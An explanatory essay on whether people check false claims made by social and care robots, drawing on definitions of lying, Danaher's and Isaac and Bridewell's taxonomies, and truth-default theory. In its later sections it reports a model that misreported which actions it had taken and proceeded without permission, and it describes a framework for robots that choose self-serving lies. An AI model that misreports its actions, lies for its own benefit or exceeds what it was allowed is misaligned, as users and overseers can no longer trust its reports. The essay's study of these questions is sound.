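# Deception and warranting in social robots: do people check what a machine tells them?

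## The question and the argument behind it

Social robots are physical robots that interact with people through speech, gesture or facial expression. They make claims about the world, other people and themselves, and some of those claims are false. Researchers in robotics, communication and ethics study when such claims deceive and whether listeners notice. Some of this work is based on the suspicion that if people assume a machine does not lie, they may check its claims less than they would check a person's.

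An eighty-year-old woman who lives alone might ask her care robot at ten in the morning whether she still has to take her medicine. If the robot says she took it at eight, she can accept the answer or walk to the kitchen and check her pill box, which has a compartment for each day. If the answer is false and she accepts it, she will miss a dose, and nothing in the conversation will have warned her.

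The case is invented but realistic. Several robots on the market or in trials already remind people to take their medicine, and it would be a small step for them to report whether the person took it. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, based on an example by Yorick Wilks. A care robot advises an older person on what to wear for the weather, gets it wrong one day, and the person falls ill. When the family complains, the company points to small print in which it denies all blame and tells users to rely on the robot at their own risk.

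### What social robots are and where people use them

By most definitions, a robot has a body, sensors that take in its surroundings, and motors or other actuators that act on them. Nyholm and colleagues call a robot social when its designers mean it to interact with people in interpersonal ways. Social robots don't have to look human. Paro looks like a baby seal and responds to touch, while NAO and Pepper are stylised humanoids.

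A chatbot on a screen has no body, so it falls outside the definition, though usage varies. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that run on language models. They excluded chatbots because they wanted to know what a body adds, but they included robots simulated in virtual reality. The boundary matters because some of the experiments on whether people believe machines used text chatbots, and those results apply to robots only if having a body makes little difference.

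The closest real examples to the pill case come from care for older people. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) says that ElliQ, a tabletop companion that can start a conversation unprompted, gives medication and appointment reminders in thousands of American homes. UTMB is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with one for about eight weeks. The South Korean startup Hyodol says about 14,500 of its care dolls are in use. *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP report, describes a 78-year-old user whose doll reminds her about meals and medication and tells her that it loves her.

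Some users remember too little to check what a robot tells them. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing with a couple in their fifties. The robot prompts the husband, who has dementia, to eat lunch, drink water and exercise, and it helps the couple with medication reminders. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a four-legged robot with a tablet screen that would do similar work for people with Alzheimer's disease. If a robot tells a user with dementia that she took her pill at eight, she may be able to check only by looking in the pill box or asking another person, whereas a healthy user could also try to remember taking it.

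Outside care, social robots mostly greet people and show them the way. The International Federation of Robotics, in a release that LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025. Nearly half move goods. Hospitality robots were the second-largest group, and most of those guide visitors, staff information points or let someone take part remotely. The federation drew its figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale them up to the whole industry. It gives no total for social robots.

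### Where a robot's sentences come from

"You took it at eight" can reach the loudspeaker by three routes, and the causes of a false statement differ with the route.

The oldest is a fixed script. A developer writes the sentence in advance and sets the condition for the robot to play it. In the pill case, the condition might be a log entry made when the user answered "yes" to the eight o'clock reminder. If she answered "yes" and then put the tablet down to pick up the telephone, the log and the sentence are both wrong, even though the machine worked as planned. Scripts can also include claims that no log could support. Kim Ji-hee, the head of Hyodol, wrote the greeting that the doll gives a user who comes home, which includes "I waited for you all day".

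Many newer robots use a language model, a program that composes text by computing which words are likely to come next. In *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) found that developers of care robots commonly take an existing machine such as Pepper or NAO, leave its movement controls largely as they were, and add a language model for conversation. Software turns the user's speech into text, the model composes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

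The attraction is flexibility. In 90 spoken trials for *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026), a robot with a language model carried out 93.3% of its instructions correctly, against 48.9% for a program that matched keywords. The keyword program could do nothing with an indirect request such as "I'm thirsty". (Success here meant doing the right thing. Whether the robot's statements were true is another matter, and the trials did not score it.)

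When a robot uses a language model, nobody approves its sentences before the user hears them. If the user asks about the morning's medicine, the model may produce a fluent answer that isn't based on any record. Such an answer, usually called a hallucination, is an error made without intent to mislead, but it can still lead to a missed dose. Qiu and colleagues list hallucinations and outdated information among the failures of current care robots, and they describe the safeguards as modest. Some developers instruct the model not to give medical advice, and some restrict it to approved hospital sources. Few studies report systematically how their robots fail, or what a carer should do when the system is unsure. Participants in *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) complained that the scripted robot repeated itself and that the one with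 a language model sometimes gave inappropriate answers.

A robot may also have a human operator. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), another AFP report, describes a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can stand in for a doctor working remotely. If the patient knows about the doctor, this is close to a telephone call, except that the doctor is also physically represented by the robot. The situation is different when the operator is hidden, as is routine in "Wizard of Oz" studies. In these, an experimenter steers the robot and chooses or speaks its lines while the participant believes the machine is acting alone. Wang and colleagues list this method among those typical of their field, and *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) is about how the design of the operator's controls shapes the conversation. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, defend the practice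 as often necessary but warn that a clever human operator can lead people to credit robots with more ability than they have.

The pill case is hardest when a hidden operator is answering. A lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. A remote operator can lie in this ordinary sense, perhaps to avoid a long conversation about tablets. A user who reasons that machines do not lie would then be applying that rule to a person, and she has no obvious way to find out where her answer came from. Even a single product can use more than one source. The Hyodol doll, for example, converses through ChatGPT and also plays written scripts.

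### Believing, trusting, relying and checking

Four things that the woman might do are easy to run together.

She *believes* the claim if she thinks she had her tablet at eight. She *trusts* the robot if she has a general attitude towards it as a speaker, for example that it is competent and means her well. Aroyo and colleagues separate trust in the information a robot gives from trust in its physical abilities, and only the first is relevant here. She *relies* on the claim if she acts on it and leaves today's tablet where it is. She *checks* the claim if she tests it against something other than the robot's word, such as by looking in the box or telephoning the neighbour who was there at breakfast. Asking the robot "are you sure?" is not a check, because both answers come from the same source.

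Any of these can occur without the others. She may believe the robot completely and still look in the box because she promised her daughter she would. She may distrust it after a week of silly answers but still believe this claim because she half remembers the glass of water. She may doubt the claim and rely on it anyway, reasoning that one missed dose does less harm than two doses in a morning. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues that Aroyo and colleagues recount, for example, people rated an erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were no less willing to do the odd things it asked.

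The choice of measurement therefore matters. A questionnaire can measure trust and, if carefully designed, belief. Observing whether people follow a robot's instructions measures reliance. To measure checking, researchers have to give participants a way to verify what the robot says, such as a pill box they can open, and record whether they use it. Much of the research on robots and deception has measured belief or obedience, so readers have to infer whether people would check. The example of the woman and her promise to her daughter shows that this inference is risky.

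Some checks are also better than others. An empty compartment shows that the tablet left the box, but not whether she swallowed it. The box is still useful as a check because the robot cannot easily alter its contents. Communication researchers study a related judgement, called warranting, about how immune information is to manipulation by the person it describes.

### The argument

Separating the suspicion about machines and lies into its premises makes it testable. Each premise below comes with the kind of evidence that would count for or against it.

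1. **Users assume that machines do not lie.** It would support this if people who heard the same falsehood from a robot and from a person called only the person's a lie, and it would refute it if they credited robots with lies and motives just as readily.
2. **This assumption removes a reason for doubt.** The premise gains support if people who hold the assumption more firmly are less suspicious of the same claim, and loses it if they are equally suspicious, for instance because they fear a malfunction instead.
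3. **With less doubt, users check less.** Here the evidence has to be recorded checks (opened boxes, calls to the neighbour) that become rarer as doubt falls; if people check out of habit or because the stakes are high, whatever they think of the speaker, the premise is wrong.
4. **So false claims by robots pass more easily than false claims by people.** An experiment could confirm this by having a robot and a person make the same false claim at the same stakes and finding that more listeners let the robot's claim through unchecked, and could refute it by finding no difference or the reverse.

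The argument is plausible on its face, but the move from an absence of lies to an absence of checks has a gap in it. A speaker can be wrong without lying. Suppose the woman puts the chance that a claim is false because the speaker is lying at *l*, and the chance that it is false because the speaker is mistaken at *e*. Her total doubt is *l* + *e*. If she weighs the matter up at all, she should check when

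(*l* + *e*) × *H* > *c*,

where *H* is the harm of acting on a false claim and *c* is the trouble of checking, in the same units. The no-lie assumption sets *l* to zero and leaves *e* alone. With made-up numbers: she thinks a human carer lies about medicine one time in a hundred and is mistaken four times, so her doubt is 5%. If she thinks the robot is mistaken equally often, her doubt about it is 4%. Let the harm be 100 and the trouble of walking to the kitchen 4.5. She then checks the carer and not the robot, as the argument predicts. But if she thinks that the robot is mistaken eight times in a hundred, she has more reason to check the robot than the carer, and she can go on believing that it never lies.

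Much therefore depends on whether people who assume a machine won't lie also assume it won't make mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues make the same distinction between overtrust in a robot's integrity and overtrust in its reliability. They also suggest that people might expect human mistakes from a robot with human traits, but trust a plainer machine because they believe machines are objective. If so, a friendly face could make the woman more ready to imagine both that the robot has motives and that it has mixed up Tuesday and Wednesday.

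People may also have very little doubt for the no-lie assumption to remove. According to truth-default theory, people believe what they hear without considering whether it is true until something prompts them to doubt it. If so, they would be no more suspicious of a human carer who said "you took it at eight" than of a robot that said the same, and the no-lie assumption would matter only after something had gone wrong, such as a headache at noon.

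The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it is wrong. People might accept a robot's false claims because they think machines keep better records than carers do, without considering whether the robot could be lying. An experiment that compares only how often listeners accept each speaker's false claims cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers also have to choose which person to compare the robot with. The woman might look in the box after a remark from a new agency carer but not after the same remark from her daughter.

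## What counts as a lie or a deception by a robot

Suppose the robot tells the woman that she took her tablet at eight, but the tablet is still in its compartment. The statement is false. Whether it is also a lie depends on facts she cannot see, and scholars disagree about which facts matter.

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay studied what ordinary English speakers count as a lie. They wrote short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive the listener. Readers then judged how far each statement was a lie. In a passage quoted by the linguistics blog hellog (2016), Coleman and Kay report that the speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, followed by intent to deceive and then actual falsity. Philosophers use similar criteria but define lying more precisely. The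 most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, defines a lie as a statement by someone who does not believe it and wants someone else to believe it. By that definition, a speaker who tries to lie but is accidentally right has still lied.

### The criteria applied to robots

A scripted robot that plays the sentence because of a wrong log entry meets only the criterion of falsity, which counts least. The program contains nothing like a belief that she missed her dose. The closest thing to a belief is the log, which records that she took the tablet. The developer expected the sentence to be true whenever it played.

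A script comes closer to a lie when its writer knows it is false. Someone who writes "I waited for you all day" for a doll presumably knows that dolls don't wait. It is harder to say whether the writer wants users to believe the line or only to enjoy it, as they might enjoy a puppet show. On the philosophers' definition, the line is a lie only if the writer wants users to believe it.

It is hard to establish that a language model is being untruthful. Thormann (2026) notes in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that philosophers dispute whether such models have beliefs and intentions. The pill case may not require settling that dispute. If the model has no record of the morning and composes a likely-sounding reply, there is no more reason to think it believes she missed her tablet than to think it believes she took it. Its reply is false but not untruthful.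 The case is harder if the robot's software has passed the log to the model, the log shows an unanswered reminder, and the model still replies that she took the tablet. The system then holds information that contradicts its statement. Anyone who calls that information a belief would then have to ask what purpose the false answer served.

A remote operator can meet all three criteria, and recognizing this doesn't require a theory of machine minds. If he sees through the robot's camera that the compartment is full, but wants to finish his shift and so tells her she took the tablet, he is lying to her through the robot. If he tells her this because he is looking at yesterday's picture by accident, he has made an honest error.

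### Lying, bullshit, pandering and paltering

People also mislead each other without lying. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, wanted software to be able to tell deceptive speakers from mistaken ones, because it makes sense to confront a liar but to correct someone who is misinformed. They classify a speaker by what he believes and by whether he has an *ulterior motive*, meaning a goal he puts above telling the truth or the other goals that a conversation implies. A listener who thinks that a statement is wrong then has six possible explanations.

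| What the speaker believes about the statement | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| It is false | Lying | Misspeaking |
| The speaker does not know | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| It is true | Paltering | False belief |

Pandering, which is saying what the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true, can occur in any row of the middle column.

The woman's robot could produce all of these. The operator who says "You took it at eight" to get off his shift is lying. If the maker has set up the robot to keep her talking above all else, and it replies "Yes, at eight, with a glass of water" without any record of the morning, the reply is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. He used the word for statements made by a speaker who neither knows nor cares whether they are true. "You never forget your tablets" is pandering if the software picks the line because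 she likes hearing it and the maker wants her to renew her subscription.

Paltering means misleading someone with the truth. For example, a woman asks her robot whether she took her tablet, and it answers, "Your reminder went off at eight on the dot." The company chose that wording so that she wouldn't notice that the robot had failed to record her answer to the reminder. People can miss this kind of deception even if they check what the robot said. If she looks in the robot's log, she will find that the reminder did go off at eight, and she will still miss a dose. She has to check whether she took the tablet, which the robot's answer didn't address.

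The same words can fall into more than one category. *Reasoning About Deceit*, by Bridewell and Isaac, gives the example of a used-car salesman who praises a car's wheels. He may know that the wheels are bad, have no idea whether they are good, or know that they are good and hope that nobody looks at the engine. Checking the wheels is not enough to tell which of these is true.

In *Deception detection in educational AI*, Salem and Sumi (2024) wrote scripts for all four kinds of deception and played them to 22 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Japanese school. Their robot was Furhat, a head with a projected face. It told the pupils that people in Suriname eat penguins for dinner (lying), invited them to the site of a "Famous Bear Battle" in Nagoya (paltering), asked for their votes as administrator of the moon (pandering) and explained how the battle had given the people of Nagoya a "super sugarcane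 gene" (bullshit). Most pupils thought the robot was telling the truth, and all of them were surprised when the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

The experiment had no human teacher for comparison, and it recorded whether participants believed the robot, not whether they checked its claims. The scripts also blur the categories. Because the bear battle never happened, the invitation is not a palter in Isaac and Bridewell's sense but something closer to a lie used to persuade.

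### What a robot can deceive people about

Isaac and Bridewell's categories concern what a speaker believes and wants. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, sorts deceptions by their subject, and he includes looks and gestures as well as speech. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally have of such signals, and when this serves an ulterior end of the robot itself or of somebody else. He distinguishes three types:

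- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when a doll with no feelings tells its owner that it loves her.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. In an example that Danaher takes from earlier writers, a robot turns its eyes away from the user while a concealed camera goes on recording.

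The types differ in how easily a user could check them. A user can check the external claim by looking in the pill box, but can't check a claim about love that way. A user would look for a hidden camera only if they already suspected there was one.

Danaher argues that superficial state deception is mostly not deception at all. He reasons that nobody has direct access to another person's feelings, so people judge them by behaviour, and other evidence does not override it. If a person who acted normally turned out to have very little brain tissue, for example, we would not dismiss her feelings as fake. A robot that behaves consistently and completely as if it cared therefore gives us the same kind of grounds for treating its care as real. This is a claim about evidence for ethical purposes, and Danaher leaves open what goes on inside the machine. He quotes one opponent, Sherry Turkle, as writing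 that "simulated love is never love". *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* notes that researchers call this dispute the "Deception Objection" and remain divided over it.

Danaher's test is stricter than it first looks, because he grants that painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see. He says people should check whether its gaze follows them or whether it can describe their clothes. The doll that says "I waited for you all day" would probably fail this kind of test, because it did nothing during the day that amounts to waiting. His argument may defend some future companion robot against the charge of deception better than it defends the ones now on sale.

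*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes an intermediate position, *partial deception*, in which people know they are dealing with a machine and still respond to it emotionally, for instance by hesitating to hurt it. If that counts as deception, telling the woman that her doll is a machine will not end it, because she already knows.

### Whether deception requires intent

Danaher's definition still requires the deception to serve some end. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, drop this requirement. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief and argue that nobody need have intended it. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible, and evolution has no intentions. Some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby and give up their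 bed for it, although the manufacturer was only making a toy. Sharkey and Sharkey apply the same reasoning to Paro, the robot seal. Its makers wanted to comfort people, but if its movements give a patient the illusion that it has a mind, she has been deceived. They distinguish this from lying, and follow the philosopher Sissela Bok in accepting that a person who passes on a falsehood in good faith may deceive but does not lie.

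Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, define deception much more narrowly. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, they hold that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and that a robot's design deceives only if it misleads people into thinking that the robot is a real human or animal. Paro is not deceptive by this standard, since a patient can take comfort from it without believing that it is a seal. This view is attractive because it reserves the charge of deception for cases where somebody is to blame.

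Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, are closer to Sharkey and Sharkey. They call humanlike design deceptive, whether or not the designer intends it, and grade it by how much the machine claims for itself. A robot that says "Remember, I am just a robot" is at level one, "I believe in you! Keep going!" is at level two, and "I will miss you if you die" is at level three, the highest. (They also define deception as a deliberate act, which is hard to square with the unintended cases.)

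A robot with a low battery might tell a woman, "I'm tired, let's stop for today." For Sharkey and Sharkey, whether this deceives her depends on what she comes to believe. It doesn't if she hears the sentence as a way of talking about the battery, but it does if she thinks the robot feels worn out, and perhaps feels guilty herself for keeping it up. On Sorell and Draper's threshold, there is no deception in either case, because she knows that she isn't talking to a person. That seems sensible when the battery is low, but less so if the battery is full and the maker has the robot plead tiredness after twenty minutes because every further minute of conversation costs money. She still doesn't take the robot for a person, so the threshold still rules out deception, although the maker has deliberately given her a false reason for stopping.

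Suppose a maker advertises that its robot detects falls in every room, knowing that the sensor does not reach the bathroom. A user asks the robot whether it will notice if she falls there, and it repeats the advertisement. This meets Sorell and Draper's general definition of deception, because the company intentionally creates a false belief, but it does not meet their threshold for robots, because nobody mistakes the robot for a human or an animal. Perhaps they meant the threshold to cover only a robot's looks and manner, but then they need another rule for what it says.

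Sharkey and Sharkey can immediately call the advertisement a deception, but they would have to do so even if the marketing department had believed what the engineers told it. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives the woman whenever she believes its wrong weather forecast. Thormann similarly objects that definitions of AI deception that consider only behaviour do not consistently separate deception from error.

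The wide sense of deception suits a regulator who wants to prevent harm, because a woman who has fallen in the bathroom waits just as long for help whatever the company intended. But the no-lie assumption, "it has no reason to lie to me", is a claim about motives, so we can judge whether a user is right to make it only if our sense of deception includes motives.

### Is it true that a machine does not lie?

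Operators and makers can lie through a machine, so "a machine does not lie" is false as a claim about what comes out of its loudspeaker. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes another man's love letters. In Salem and Sumi's classroom, the researchers wrote the robot's words, a member of their laboratory read them out and supplied the facial movements, and an experimenter steered the gaze, but the pupils were surprised that the robot had lied to them.

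The sentence is more accurate as a claim about the machine's own intent. It is true of a robot that plays recordings. Whether it is true of other machines depends on how engineers build them, and some have tried to build one that lies. Wagner's *Lies and Deception* describes a framework that would let a robot work out when to state a falsehood. The robot represents an encounter as a table that lists each party's possible actions and gives the net benefit to each party for every combination. A rule then selects an action, such as the one that is best for the robot, its partner, or the two together.

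Suppose the robot forgot the reminder. In made-up numbers, admitting this is worth −2 to the robot and 5 to the woman, while telling her that she took the tablet is worth 1 to the robot and −6 to her. A robot whose rule favours itself tells her that she took it (1 against −2). One whose rule favours her admits the mistake (5 against −6), and so does one that adds the two values (3 against −5). Wagner calls a falsehood that benefits the speaker at the listener's expense a *deceptive lie*. He counts a white lie that spares someone's feelings as a lie, but not a deceptive one. In earlier work with Ronald Arkin, he had a robot lay a false trail in a game of hide-and-seek.

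A robot of this kind would hold the information that its statement is false and would choose the statement for its effect on the listener. One can go on doubting that it has beliefs or intentions, but the woman would be wrong to rely on its having no motive. A person still had to choose the rule and fill in the values, so the Cyrano question applies here too. (What ordinary people would call a lie in such a case is an empirical matter, which the philosopher Markus Kneer has studied by experiment.)

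### What current language models do

A language model can make false statements about itself without being programmed to. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports an interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown more deception than its predecessor in internal tests. In particular, it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. Jain said it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

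OpenAI had meant the model for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and the tests did not involve a robot. But a care robot makes the same kind of statement when it says "I reminded you at eight" or "I've told your daughter". It is unclear from Jain's description which of Isaac and Bridewell's categories the false reports belong to. A model that falsely reports a task as done may have a record of its failure and conceal it, or it may only be producing the sentence that usually ends a task. OpenAI uses "deception" for both, but only the first resembles a lie.

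Better figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025). It penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance, because the firm argues that tests which reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones give models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

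Rates differ widely between models. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would score zero, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual knowledge, but that ranking counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model admits what it doesn't know.

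The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it differs from the overall error rate. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and had a 51% hallucination rate would give about 20 wrong answers and decline about 20 times. The questions are hard and concern public facts, so the results don't show how often a robot would be wrong about a pill. The test also does not distinguish lies from mistakes, because it records only that an answer was wrong.

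A language model's guesses could be classed as bullshit or as ignorance. If a laboratory's way of scoring answers has trained a model to attempt every question, one could say that its goal of giving some answer outranks its goal of giving a true one, which is roughly what Isaac and Bridewell mean by an ulterior motive. One could also say that the model has no goals and is just wrong. Either way, the woman has the same reason to look in the pill box. Even if she were certain that neither her robot nor anyone behind it would ever lie to her, the robot could still make an honest error. How likely that is depends partly on which language model the maker has installed, and she probably doesn't know.

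## Why people believe statements until something prompts doubt

The chance of an honest error gives the woman a reason to look in the pill box, but that reason helps her only if she thinks of it. The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory, which he set out in full in 2014, to explain what prompts people to doubt a statement and what they do next.

The timing of the prompt can matter. Targow (2020), the defendant's lawyer in a Californian murder appeal, used the theory in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* and attached Levine's article. The trial judge had made the defence delay its opening statement until the prosecution had finished. Targow argued that the jurors therefore had no context for doubting a key witness while she was testifying, and had already made up their minds by the time they got it.

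### From belief to verdict

Applied to the woman and her tablet, the process in Levine's 2014 article runs like this:

1. She hears "you took it at eight" and believes it. She hasn't judged the robot to be honest, because the question never came up.
2. Something happens that could prompt doubt. Levine calls this a trigger.
3. If the trigger is strong enough, or several weak ones add up, she crosses a first threshold and becomes suspicious. She now neither believes nor disbelieves the claim.
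4. She goes back over what she heard and looks for evidence, either in her memory or in the world.
5. If the evidence crosses a second, higher threshold, she concludes that the robot deceived her. If it clears the robot, she actively judges the claim honest. If it does neither, she may stay suspicious for a while, but in the end she goes back to believing.

She could look in the pill box at the fourth step, but she may instead search her memory, find no evidence either way, and go back to believing the robot. A good excuse can also settle her doubts. Earle's (2023) dissertation comparing Levine's theory with warranting theory, *The Role of Perceived Motivation and Ability in Warranting Value Assessments*, describes a study in which people worried less about possibly deceptive acts when the justification seemed appropriate. If the robot explains that its camera was updating at breakfast, she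 might stop doubting it.

People tend to believe what they are told even when they are strongly suspicious. Levine writes on his website that in his first experiment, as a graduate student, he tried to make participants suspicious, and even the most suspicious group leaned towards belief. He has never seen a lean towards disbelief in his own data.

The best evidence that people rarely consider deception unless prompted comes from experiments by David Clare and Timothy Levine. Participants heard true and false statements, some plausible and some not, either face to face or on video. Some had to judge first whether the speaker was honest. Others first listed what they had been thinking, and fewer than 5% of them mentioned honesty or deception. Thought lists can miss passing doubts, but doubts too faint to write down are probably too weak to make people check a statement.

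People lean much less towards belief when researchers ask them outright whether a message is honest. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, a comparison of people with language models, the human participants judged between 59% and 64% of messages honest, and their accuracy was close to chance. Levine argues that such figures understate everyday belief because being in a lie-detection experiment itself prompts doubt. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he illustrates this by telling readers that, until that sentence, most of them will not have wondered whether he really wrote his own book.

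Levine considers the default sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. He and Hee Sun Park put this into a formula:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies).

Suppose a listener believes 90% of truths and catches 20% of lies (the numbers are made up). If half of what she hears is lies, as in many experiments, she is right 55% of the time. If only 5% of it is lies, she is right 86.5% of the time. A robot that never lies can still lower her accuracy. If 30% of its answers are honest errors, and she catches those no better than lies, she is right 69% of the time.

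### Which triggers a robot can set off

Levine names five triggers for doubt: an apparent motive to lie, behaviour that looks dishonest, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with something the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. He adds that there may be others.

People know that others lie for a reason, so an apparent motive can prompt doubt. In experiments by Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair, listeners almost always believed confessions but often doubted denials of wrongdoing, since a guilty person has a reason to deny and hardly anyone has a reason to confess falsely. A human carer who forgot the eight o'clock round has a reason to say that the woman took her tablet. If the robot forgot, the woman is unlikely to think it has a similar motive to lie, such as fear of its supervisor.

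*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) mathematically models a trusting user who assumes that a robot acts only to achieve its objective. She doesn't consider that its actions might be meant to influence her, and a robot whose objective differs from hers can exploit that. People may trust chatbots in a similar way. According to ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News* (2026), many respondents in a small study by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation worried about political bias in traditional news but thought chatbots were neutral, and the chatbots' factual errors did not change their minds.

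Still, people can see motives in very simple robots. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on a card game with two robots that looked like desk lamps. One robot "shuffled" and played against them, and the other advised them which card to pick. For some participants, the adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round. The two robots then turned to each other and made their winning gesture. Participants saw this as deception and thought worse of robots in general, at least for a time.

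Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, had 80 people play rock-paper-scissors against a NAO robot. Players credited the robot with more beliefs, intentions and desires when it changed its hand after losing than when it stretched its fingers. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a robot that cheated to win seemed more like an agent than one that cheated to lose.

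All of these games gave the robot something to win, but a medication reminder gives it nothing obvious to gain. The pill case also involves a spoken falsehood. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues cite research in which players took a robot's deceptive actions as deliberate but its deceptive words as unintentional.

Odd behaviour, such as hesitating or looking away, can make people suspect that a speaker is lying. Levine thinks such signs mislead more than they help, because looking honest has little to do with being honest. Esposito and colleagues write that nobody has yet built involuntary signs of lying into a robot, and they propose doing so to make deception more transparent. For now, a robot's voice sounds the same whether what it says is right or wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) suggests that the authoritative style of a language model's invented answers may even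 invite trust. A robot that freezes halfway through a sentence does seem odd, but a listener would probably suspect a fault rather than a lie.

Inconsistency can prompt doubt. If the robot tells its user at ten that she took her tablet and at eleven that it is time to take it, she can notice the contradiction without any theory about the robot's motives. A robot that composes each reply afresh could well contradict itself like this, but a scripted one that reads from a single wrong log will give the same wrong answer all day.

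**Contrary knowledge.** People can be quick to doubt a robot when it contradicts what they know. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. But the students had just counted the items themselves, and the woman has comparable knowledge only if she remembers breakfast clearly or happens to see the full compartment.

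This knowledge also tends to come late. Park, Levine and colleagues found that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies well after they are told, through a confession or other evidence. If the woman starts to wonder only when she gets a headache at noon, she has already gone four hours without her medicine.

A warning from someone else can prompt doubt. For example, the woman's daughter might mention that the robot told a neighbour he had eaten lunch when he hadn't. In Levine's research, warnings from third parties reduce belief, and researchers have also tried priming suspicion of a robot newsreader. General warnings may not work so well. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) showed 658 Dutch adults news articles, some of which warned in alarming terms about disinformation made with generative AI. They then asked participants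 whether four captioned news pictures were real and how sure they were. The alarming articles did not make people significantly less certain, but they lowered trust in journalism, which the articles had not warned about. A television report on unreliable AI might likewise not change the woman's belief in her own robot.

### What the theory predicts

If users see no motive to deceive in a machine, one trigger for doubt is missing, but the other four can still prompt it. The theory therefore predicts that people will check a robot less than a human speaker when the human would have an obvious reason to lie in the same position, but not that they will always check robots less.

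Suppose the woman's neighbour, who called in at breakfast, says she took her tablet at eight. He has nothing to gain by lying, so she will probably believe him as readily as she believes the robot, without checking. If the speaker is instead a carer who arrived late and would be in trouble for a missed dose, she might go to the kitchen to check, because he has a reason to lie. She would not check if a robot that had missed its reminder said the same thing. If she has already seen that the tablet is still in its compartment, she will probably doubt all three, though she might think that the carer is lying and the robot is broken.

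Weak triggers can add up, so the robot's lack of an apparent motive to lie may matter more than its being only one of five triggers suggests. The carer's slight hesitation might not make the listener suspicious by itself, but it might once she remembers that he was late and so has a reason to lie. If the robot pauses, she has no such motive to consider alongside the pause.

An experiment on this would have to vary both the speaker and the speaker's motive, and record which participants open the box. If researchers compared a robot only with a disinterested person, they could find no difference and wrongly conclude that the no-lie assumption never matters.

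### Levine on AI and fact-checking

Levine based the theory on communication between people and later applied it to political misinformation. He argued that people are more likely to accept an implausible falsehood if it fits their own beliefs, fits the beliefs of those around them, and reaches them repeatedly (Levine, 2022). A care robot's false statement could easily meet the first and third conditions, since the woman would like to think she remembered her tablet and the robot may tell her every morning that she did.

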